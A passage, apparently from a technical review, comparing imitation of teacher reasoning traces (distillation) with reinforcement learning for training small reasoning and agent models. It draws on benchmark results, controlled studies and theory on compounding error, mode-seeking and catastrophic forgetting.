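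The final OpenThoughts model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 percent on twelve tests, against 42.9 for R1's own 7B student. Part of this lead may come from how the researchers ran the tests. They measured R1's student at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1. On AIME, OpenThinker3 scored 69.0, well above R1's student whichever group's figure is used. OpenThinker3's average was also slightly higher than those of two models that other developers had made by applying RL to R1's 7B student (52.9 and 51.6). In mid-2025, a better imitation dataset could still improve a small model as much as RL could.

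Single-attempt scores exaggerate how weak small students are. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the 7B student's score rose from 55.5 to 83.3. By the same method, the 32B student also scored 83.3 and R1, their teacher, scored 86.7. This means the 7B student could find the answer to 25 of the 30 problems and R1 to 26, but the 7B student was much less reliable on any one attempt.

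### Agent tasks

Agent tasks are a harder test of imitation than mathematics problems, which need only one long response. An agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so its mistakes change the situation it faces. For *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 records of GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, working on tasks in a computer terminal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these records and measured it on seven agent tests.

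| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Code editing in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL-Parity) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| General assistance (GAIA-127) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Financial research (FinanceAgent-Terminal) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
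| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 |

The average score nearly doubled. The researchers set the last five tests aside while developing the dataset, so the large gains in medicine and finance can't come from tuning the data to those tests. Some of the improvement probably comes from familiarity with the tools. An agent acts through a program that requires commands in a particular format, and a model that gets the format wrong fails however well it understands the task. Raoof and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each model with two such programs and counting the better result.

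Without this preparation, RL raised the 8B version of Qwen3's average on the three main tests only from 2.7 to 3.6 percent, because the model completed tasks so rarely that RL had little to reinforce. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of the teacher's records raised the average to 15.9 percent.

Variety mattered more than it had in mathematics. Increasing the number of records from 31,600 to 100,000 didn't clearly improve scores when the extra records were new attempts at the same tasks. Scores kept rising when the researchers also had a model rewrite some of the tasks into many variants. Training on agent records alone can also do harm. In experiments for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and online search, it made the student worse at interacting with its tools, while mixing in ordinary instruction data produced much better agents. An agent needs general skills throughout a task, such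 as following precise constraints and reasoning step by step.

### Choosing a teacher

Several groups have found that the strongest model available is not necessarily the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. But students that learned mathematics from QwQ averaged 44.2 across the tests, compared with 41.6 for those that learned from R1. The researchers used QwQ for their final dataset, so the model that outscored R1's 7B student had learned from a weaker teacher than R1.

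The mismatch was larger on agent tasks. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed the tasks best, but its students averaged 11.9 percent, the lowest of the group, while GLM-4.7's students averaged 18.2 percent. Ma and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they replaced their 7B teacher with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The new teacher was more accurate in school mathematics (93.5 percent against 88.8), but the 3B student's score fell from 57.7 to 54.5.

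Skilled models may leave out steps that a weaker student needs. According to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), traces from gpt-oss models tend to be concise and R1's more detailed, which would fit Ma and colleagues' result. Raoof and colleagues got better students when they kept only records with at least five rounds of interaction, even with the total number of tokens held constant. Also, GPT-5.3-Codex is closed, so its students may have seen commands without the reasoning behind them.

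Detail can't explain why QwQ taught better than R1, though. Alibaba built both QwQ and the student, so QwQ's way of writing may have been easier for the student to reproduce. None of these results isolates the cause. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) addresses this by giving four teachers the same tasks and tools, so that researchers can measure how well a teacher's records train a student separately from how well the teacher performs.

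A teacher's ability still matters somewhat. In Guha and colleagues' comparison, students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged about 30, far below students of either QwQ or R1. But a laboratory doesn't always need the most advanced model to get good training data, and openly available models with visible reasoning have often been better teachers than closed ones.

### A new skill or an old one?

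A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model competition mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its pre-training data, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare their result to LIMA's similar claim from 2023.

R1-Zero is some evidence for this. It had no teacher's traces to copy after pre-training, yet during RL it began to write longer responses, try other approaches and recheck its steps, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek's researchers believe the base model had already seen a good deal of reasoning in the mathematics and code in its pre-training data. If practice alone can bring out these habits, a teacher's traces may simply bring them out faster. Wrong solutions are also useful for training, which supports the same explanation, since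 a student can learn to check its work from a failed attempt.

The 7B Qwen model gained nothing on AIME from 17,000 traces but improved enormously with a million, so "activation" is a poor description of what happened to the smaller students. If the 7B model had only needed to see a style of working, the first few thousand examples should have been enough. More likely, it had to learn many of the individual steps, or at least become reliable at them, while the 32B model had learned most of them in pre-training. Even the 32B model seems to have gained something from large datasets beyond what it learned from the first thousand examples.

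Settling this for a given student would require sampling its base model many times on each problem and checking whether any of the solutions are correct. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to this by sampling their student 64 times per problem before fine-tuning it and scoring the most common answer. That score was still lower than the fine-tuned model's. But counting only the most common answer misses correct answers that appear just once or twice, so the base model may have been able to solve more of the problems than its score suggests.

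## Which method gains more when both train on the same problems?

DeepSeek's 32B comparison favoured imitation, but its two models had trained on different data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the methods more directly in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, using the same questions for both. RL did better for seven of the eight models tested.

The researchers wanted to know whether a company copying another's model could do better by following imitation with RL. Earlier work had assumed that the copier would stop after imitation. They started from open base models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. All the problems were in mathematics, and a program graded the RL attempts. For imitation, a teacher wrote one solution to each problem, and the student trained on each solution once. The teacher was a 14B Qwen model already trained with the same kind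 of RL, except that the smallest student learned from a 1.5B one. The researchers also tried imitation followed by RL on the five smallest models, but lacked the computing power to do so on the others.

The figures below are average percentages on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math. Minerva Math here means the larger collection of competition problems that MATH-500 comes from.

| Base model | Before | Imitation | RL | Imitation, then RL |
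|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

RL beat imitation by 1 to 5 points for six models and by 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller leads don't hold on every test. On MATH-500, for example, the 3B Qwen model scored higher after imitation (66.2) than after RL (63.4).

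Imitation followed by RL did best wherever the group tried it. For two of the Qwen models, it beat RL alone by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The small Llama and Gemma models gained more than 6 points from adding imitation before RL. They had started far lower, so RL alone had fewer successes to build on. But the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which SFT before RL gave worse results than RL alone.

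Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model that did better with imitation, tended to write a short Python program and then make up its output, since it couldn't run the program. The made-up output was often right, so RL strengthened this habit. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and imitation eliminated the habit. Imitation can therefore replace a poor method with a better one, whereas RL can entrench the poor method if it often gives correct answers.

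Javaheri and colleagues also checked whether they had made imitation look worse than it is. They let the teacher try each problem eight times and kept one correct solution, which raised the 7B student's score only from 80.1 to 80.7. Stronger teachers lowered the score, to 76.1 with a 14B model trained on R1's outputs and to 54.4 with Qwen3-14B.

That last result needs careful interpretation because the tests cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens. R1's mathematics examples averaged about three times that length, so a student that had learned to reason the same way would often be cut off before reaching an answer. The experiment is good evidence that RL beats imitating a teacher that writes short solutions, but much weaker evidence that it beats imitating long reasoning traces, which had worked so well for DeepSeek.

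### Reliability and reach

Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem from three of their small models. RL raised pass@1 more than imitation did, but imitation raised pass@k more when k was large. Imitation followed by RL had the best pass@1 and, in some cases, a higher pass@k.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose one method solves 70 percent of a set of problems and a second method solves the other 30 percent. A student that picks a method at random for each attempt has a pass@1 of 50 percent, but ten attempts at a problem will almost always include the method that works. A student that always uses the first method has a pass@1 of 70 percent, and its success rate stays at 70 percent however many attempts it makes.

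Imitation pushes a student to use both methods, because the SFT loss is high whenever the student gives little probability to something the teacher wrote. RL can end up with a model that uses only one, because a method that the model hardly ever tries earns no reward. RL after imitation starts with a student that uses both methods and can teach it when to use each. Javaheri and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they call speculative.

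The same pattern had already started an argument about whether RL teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem, a 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points on Minerva (a set of university-level questions, unrelated to the collection in the table above). In one of the group's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

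Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The RL model solved almost no AIME 2024 problem that the base model couldn't solve given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while imitation can teach it new ways of reasoning. Their evidence for the second claim was a 7B model trained on R1's outputs, which beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The comparison was not controlled, because this model had learned from DeepSeek's dataset, while the RL model it was compared with came from a separate project with its own data. Javaheri and colleagues later saw much the same pattern in models trained on the same questions, which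 makes the claim more credible.

The student may gain knowledge more than reasoning ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares R1's student with one trained only on solutions to questions its base model could already answer. The paper attributes the wider range of problems R1's student can solve to facts and techniques its base model lacked.

RL's limit may not be permanent either. Standard RL can't make use of problems the model never solves, which are the ones that would extend its abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that leading the model from easier problems to harder ones can raise the limit. Yue and colleagues presented their result as a limit of current methods, and suggested that larger training runs and tasks with many steps of interaction might overcome it.

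Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a trivial sense it could already write any solution. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking what a model can produce within a practical budget. If the model gets a thousand attempts, the RL that Yue and colleagues studied mostly made existing abilities reliable. But most users make one attempt and have no answer key for picking out a correct solution, so for them the same training added abilities.

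### Tests unlike the training problems

The best-known argument for RL concerns tasks that differ from the training data. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one version of a task and tested it on another. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Kings, queens and jacks all counted as 10 during training, but as 13, 12 and 11 in the test. A king, a nine, a three and a two make 24 under the first rule as 10 + 9 + 3 + 2, but the second rule requires a different solution, such as (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions and then had to give them as "left" and "right".

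The group first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then trained it further with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute for each. The scores below are for the changed rules, and show the percentage of card games won and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
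| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL also did better when the rules stayed the same but the pictures changed. Training on routes in New York with RL raised the model's score in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1 percent.

The SFT model scored 1.3 percent on navigation, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. Its training examples were ideal answers with no reasoning, all under the same rule, so it could reduce its loss without reading the rule. The RL model also trained on a single rule, but it received feedback on its answer and could try again several times. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one try, RL's gain in the card game under the new rule shrank to about half a point. They also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback,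 but this didn't help, and they concluded that SFT itself was the problem.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) attributes SFT's poor generalization to the training data. When the training examples varied the instructions and included reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL both under changed rules and on harder puzzles. Chu and colleagues took their examples from a puzzle-solving program and expert routes. Their results raise concerns about SFT on answers without reasoning, but the study didn't test what a student model can learn from a stronger model's reasoning.

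Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did use reasoning traces, and still found RL ahead. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, either by SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B or by RL on the same problems. They then tested it on four benchmarks of each kind:

| Tests | Before | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
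| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two methods were fairly close in mathematics and science. They differed much more on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, where imitation cut the average score by more than half. The paper prints an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four RL scores average 51.0.

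Much of that damage may have been to the format of the answers. One of the tests, HaluEval, requires a model to judge whether a response contains invented information, so guessing yes or no would score about 50 percent. The imitation student scored 2.3 percent. Ignorance can't explain a score that low. More likely, the student had stopped answering in a format the scoring software could read. That would still annoy a user, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

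The damage may also have been temporary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and the same teacher. After one pass through about 20,000 mathematics examples, they too found weak results outside mathematics. But when they continued to eight passes, scores on many of the other tests recovered from their early fall and rose above where they had started. Scores rose from 54.7 before training to 72.8 on HaluEval, from 64.2 to 68.9 on a test of following instructions, and from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA Diamond. Early in training, the student wrote very long answers and kept pursuing lines of reasoning that led nowhere, so tests at that stage understated what it could reach with more training. The result shows that imitation needn't damage other abilities. Ren and colleagues didn't train an RL model for comparison, so it doesn't show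 that imitation transfers as well as RL does.

They also trained the student on the same examples with the traces removed, leaving only the final written solutions. Its AIME score was then 17.0 percent, barely above its starting point of 14.7, compared with 66.0 when the traces were included. Training on traces from a number puzzle much like Chu and colleagues' card game raised scores to 41.7 on AIME, which tests competition mathematics, and 53.0 on GPQA Diamond, which tests science. Chu and colleagues' students, which saw only answers, failed when the game's rules changed, though the two studies used different models. Strong students benefited most from traces. Ren and colleagues found that weaker ones mostly copied their length.

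### One solution or eight

Two models can train on the same problems but different amounts of text, because a model trained by imitation often gets only one solution to each problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. RL with eight attempts at each mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Models trained on one correct solution to each of the same problems did about as well as the RL model in mathematics but worse on the other tests.

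The gap closed as the researchers added solutions. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL, the students came close to the RL model on the other tests. They matched it when the researchers also added 98,000 incorrect solutions, which brought the total to the number of attempts the model had made during RL. The larger datasets contained more of the unusual solution methods, and the students used these methods on the new tasks. Javaheri and colleagues had found no benefit from extra solutions, but they tried adding them only with their smallest model and tested it only on mathematics.

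These results are less useful than they seem to a laboratory that wants to copy a rival. Training on the best dataset beat RL, but 90 percent of that dataset's solutions came from a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL, and only 10 percent came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Someone therefore had to run RL before imitation could match it. In the experiment with one solution per problem, Qwen3-14B's solutions transferred worse than those from the student's own RL-trained copy.

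Answer format also affected these scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, Qwen3-14B's student scored 1.1 percent, far below chance, while the RL model scored 45.7 percent. Studies that report that RL "generalises" better are partly measuring whether the model still presents its answers in the way the test expects.

### Weak students and strong ones

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found that the better method depended on the student model. They trained four Qwen models that accept both images and text, and took the problems for both methods from the same source. The teachers were two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The RL method was DAPO, a refinement of group relative policy optimization. The scores are averages on four tests of mathematics with diagrams.

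| Student | Before | Imitation | RL | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

Imitation was slightly better for the two weakest models, the methods tied on the third, and RL was better for the strongest. A first round of imitation, called a cold start, raised the weakest model's final score by 7 points and did nothing for the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute these differences to how seldom the weak models succeed, the problem a cold start addresses.

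Another possible explanation is that the strongest student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained less from imitation because it had less to learn from its teachers. It was one of the two teachers itself, so some of the text it imitated was its own. The experiment can't separate the effect of a student's strength from the effect of the gap in ability between student and teacher.

The amount of data also mattered. Imitation with 2,000 examples did about as well as an older RL method with 20,000 problems. Beyond 10,000 examples, imitation levelled off or declined slightly, while RL kept improving. In some RL runs with the 7B model, however, test accuracy began to fall while the grader's scores kept rising.

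Unlike Huan and colleagues, this group found little difference between the methods on other kinds of visual task. They think this is because the teachers came from the same model family as the students. When they used traces from another source, the student lost more of its other abilities. Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

Yu and colleagues' rule about weak students doesn't fit the Oxford-led experiment, in which even a model with half a billion weights gained more from RL. This may be because Javaheri and colleagues gave their weaker models easier questions, which would have let them succeed often enough to learn. A model's size matters to RL mainly because it affects how often the model solves its training problems.

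### How good a teacher, and how much RL

Whether imitation beats RL can depend on which RL run it is compared with. Javaheri and colleagues also tested three 32B models that other groups had made from the same Qwen base. The model trained on R1's outputs averaged 91.4 percent. An RL model trained on fairly easy problems scored 85.1 percent, and another trained with DAPO on harder problems scored 93.6 percent. DeepSeek's comparison, in which imitation did better, included only one RL run.

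Even this reversal is uncertain. The 2,048-token limit applied here too, and the R1 student scored 90.2 on MATH-500, while DeepSeek had reported 94.3 for its own 32B student. Adding back those 4 points would close much of the gap. All three models also scored near the top of these tests, so differences between them are much harder to see than on AIME.

The gap in ability between teacher and student probably matters as much as the amount of RL. Students trained on R1's traces learned reasoning that RL had developed in a far larger model. In the Oxford-led experiment, most of the students learned from a model that was trained with the same kind of RL and was at most a few times larger than the best of them. RL on the student could develop much of the same ability and fit it to the student's strengths.

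A stronger teacher helps only if the student can learn from its outputs. In their work on defences against copying, Javaheri and colleagues also trained the 3B Llama model on full reasoning traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. It scored 19.4 and 19.9 percent, almost the same as when it imitated the 14B Qwen teacher (19.8 percent). It scored higher with RL alone, at 24.3 percent.

That is the closest any of these studies comes to a laboratory copying a leading rival, but it is not very close, because neither teacher was its maker's most capable model even then and the student was tiny. The other controlled comparisons used open teachers with at most 32 billion weights, or no language model at all. Few controlled comparisons use a current frontier model as the teacher, partly because outsiders seldom have its traces and RL on a large student costs more than most university groups can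 spend. RL's advantage over imitation is therefore best established for small models that learn from modest teachers, and nobody has shown publicly how it changes when both are large.

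## Why might practice against a grader teach what imitation cannot?

Without controlled experiments on frontier models, any prediction about them depends on why RL did better in experiments on small models. Researchers have suggested that an imitator never learns to recover from its own mistakes, that it copies methods it can't carry out well, that it can't surpass its teacher, and that it forgets more of what it knew before. These explanations lead to different predictions for a laboratory with a strong teacher and a large student. RL is also limited, because it can only reinforce successes that the model produces.

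### Recovering from mistakes

When a student model trained only on a teacher's text makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation the teacher never got into. It has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. A self-driving car trained on recordings of a careful driver has the same problem once it drifts toward the edge of the road.

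Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared this with on-policy training, in which the student acts and the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student reaches:

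$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over right after it. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, imitation can cause up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra mistakes, while on-policy training causes at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 when $u$ is 1.

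The square comes from multiplying the number of slips by the number of later steps each can affect. Over 100 steps, the student makes 0.1 slips on average, and a slip leaves about 50 steps remaining. If the student gets all of those wrong, it averages about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if it recovers at once. The bound of 10 is therefore a worst case, but not a wildly pessimistic one. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the same numbers give 4.7 mistakes.

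On-policy training has this advantage only when mistakes are recoverable. If one slip ruins the rest of the task even for the teacher, $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case both bounds are 10. The result also supports on-policy distillation more directly than RL. Both train the student on its own mistakes, but a grader that checks the final answer doesn't supply the right next step, whereas the teacher in Ross and colleagues' method does.

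A more serious objection is that the first bound counts disagreements step by step, while the SFT loss depends on the probability of the whole response. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzed the whole-response loss and showed that the number of examples the student needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This result assumes that the student uses the same weights at every step and can match the teacher exactly, and that the task has a single overall score.

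To see why, let $D$ be the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for complete responses. For any grader with scores from 0 to 1, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the guarantee

$$\text{score}(\text{student}) \ge \text{score}(\text{teacher}) - D$$

If $D$ is 0.1, the student's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the teacher's, whether a response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators to control a simulated walker and play an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not widen the gap between imitator and teacher. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut. In theory, when the teacher acts partly at random, as a language model does, the number of examples the student needs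 can still grow with $T^2$ if each step gets its own score, but not if a grader gives one mark for the final answer.

Most students are smaller than their teachers and can't match them exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that such students' errors can again grow with the length of the response. Even when a good student model exists, SFT can settle on one whose squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is larger by a factor proportional to the number of tokens. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't depend on mistakes by the student. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 calls for an unusual response of 10,000 tokens, which the student fits badly. The response adds to the loss at every token, so it can outweigh the other 9,999 prompts. The student then gets worse at those prompts in order to fit the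 unusual response better, and more data doesn't fix this.

Compounding error thus plausibly handicaps the small students in the controlled experiments, and should matter less for a student nearly as capable as its teacher. Reasoning traces may reduce it further. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound for a 1,000-step task allows every step to be wrong, yet R1's students write far longer traces and often reach the right answer. Their mistakes must usually be recoverable, perhaps because the false starts and corrections in R1's traces show them how to recover. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much the mismatch between training text and a model's own text matters in practice.

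### Using methods that suit the student

Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half. The student succeeds 90 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. If it copies the teacher's mix of methods exactly, its success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent.

Let $q$ be the student's probability of choosing A. SFT minimises the first of these expressions, and RL maximises the second:

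$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(q) = -\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q) \qquad J(q) = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$$

| Use of method A | SFT loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 82% |
| 99% | 2.31 | 89% |

Every move toward A beyond 50 percent improves the student's results but increases its SFT loss. RL keeps moving the student toward A, and its success rate approaches 90 percent.

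The general version of this argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The order matters because $p$ determines which responses count most. SFT minimises the divergence with the teacher as $p$, which pushes the student toward everything the teacher often writes. Researchers call this mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, such as a favoured method. Javaheri and colleagues prove that a form of RL with a bonus for varied output minimises the divergence with the student as $p$ and an ideal teacher that strongly prefers correct answers as the second distribution. This version is mode-seeking, which means the student is penalised heavily for writing wrong answers but comparatively little for neglecting some of the right ones.

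The two directions lead to different results only when the student can't match its target, because both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical. The A-and-B example also assumes the student's success rates stay at 90 and 10 percent, but training on the teacher's B solutions should make it better at B. A student that learned to succeed 90 percent of the time with either method would lose nothing by copying the teacher's mix. A developer who knew the student was weak at B could also remove the B solutions from the data. As with compounding error, RL's advantage under this explanation is smaller when the student is nearly as able as the teacher.

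Concentrating on one method also has a drawback, because RL reinforces whatever works now. If the student could reach 95 percent with B after enough practice, RL might still train it out of using B while B's success rate was 10 percent. Javaheri and colleagues' one exception, the model that made up the output of Python programs, seems to have got stuck in this way.

### Surpassing the teacher

If a teacher model solves 40 percent of a set of problems, a perfect copy of it also solves 40 percent. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling because its objective doesn't include a teacher. This simplest argument for practice is correct about exact copies, but developers don't have to copy everything a teacher writes.

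Suppose a teacher solves a particular problem in 40 percent of its attempts. A developer who collects eight attempts has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution, since 1 − 0.6⁸ = 0.983. A student that learns to reproduce only the correct solutions will solve this problem every time. If $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability of writing response $y$ and $R(y)$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the filtered data follows the distribution

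$$p_{\text{filtered}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,R(y')}$$

With filtering, the student's ability is limited by what the teacher can do in several attempts rather than in one. But filtering requires a grader, so the extra ability comes from combining imitation with the source of information that RL uses.

The gains from filtering have often been small, and filtering can't help much when the teacher is usually right. When Javaheri and colleagues kept only correct solutions, their smallest student improved from 35.8 to 36.6 percent, well short of the 40.3 percent it reached with RL. Their 1.5B student did much worse with filtered data, at 42.9 percent against 61.1.

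A student can also surpass its teacher when it trains on its own attempts. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes models that had to fix a bug in a function without changing anything else. A teacher trained with SFT fixed 77.5 percent of unfamiliar kinds of bug, but rewrote far more code than necessary. Its student wrote its own fixes while the teacher scored each token. The student fixed 80.0 percent, and its unnecessary changes, measured by edit distance, fell from 0.45 to 0.06. The author tentatively suggests that the teacher's scores were more useful when they applied to mistakes the student made itself. This was one small experiment on an unusual task, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a student cannot surpass its teacher.

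Li and Liu argue more broadly that imitation is limited by what the demonstrations cover. The SFT loss is the same whether a solution comes from a person, a stronger model, a search program or the student's own successful attempts. In their view, a student can learn any behaviour that the demonstrations contain enough examples of, but SFT gives it no way to discover one that they lack. They say researchers should compare RL with SFT on filtered samples before crediting RL with creating an ability. Hou and colleagues' results fit this view, since SFT on a large enough set of attempts matched RL.

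The coverage argument also applies to compounding error, because a student that can't recover from its mistakes lacks demonstrations of recovery. But it doesn't explain where the missing demonstrations will come from. Once an RL run has succeeded, anyone with access to its outputs can turn them into an SFT dataset, as Hou and colleagues did, but nobody has that dataset beforehand. A laboratory copying a stronger rival can train on the rival's outputs, while the leading laboratory has no better model to copy and has to find new solutions through practice, search or human effort.

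Li and Liu accept that RL can create new abilities when developers combine it with search, tools or interaction that bring in solutions the model would otherwise almost never reach. But they don't think using a reward is enough to show that RL has created new abilities.

### Keeping old abilities

Training on a new task often damages unrelated abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, then tested its general knowledge, common sense, programming and ability to follow instructions. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Because training settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. RL left the old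 abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

The paper's proposed explanation is that, of all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model, because it only reweights responses the model already writes. SFT pulls the model toward the text in the dataset, however far that is from the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network could answer with any digit of the same parity, so 4 and 8 were equally good answers to a picture of a 4. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.6 for 4, 0.2 for 8 and 0.2 for 9. Removing the 9 and rescaling gives 0.75 for 4 and 0.25 for 8. This is the closest distribution to the start that is always right, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. An SFT dataset that labelled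 every even digit "8" would move all the probability to 8, with a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but the second's divergence from the start would be about seven times as large.

The real network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost. A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 percent in the language models. They also proved that RL finds the closest perfect solution, but only in a simplified setting and when closeness is measured by the KL divergence with the trained model first. The best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was the divergence with the starting model first.

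Unlike SFT, RL trains the student on its own text and penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately, using RL that ignored wrong answers and offline training that penalised wrong answers in other models' text. The first preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary RL, while the second caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the penalties for preserving old abilities.

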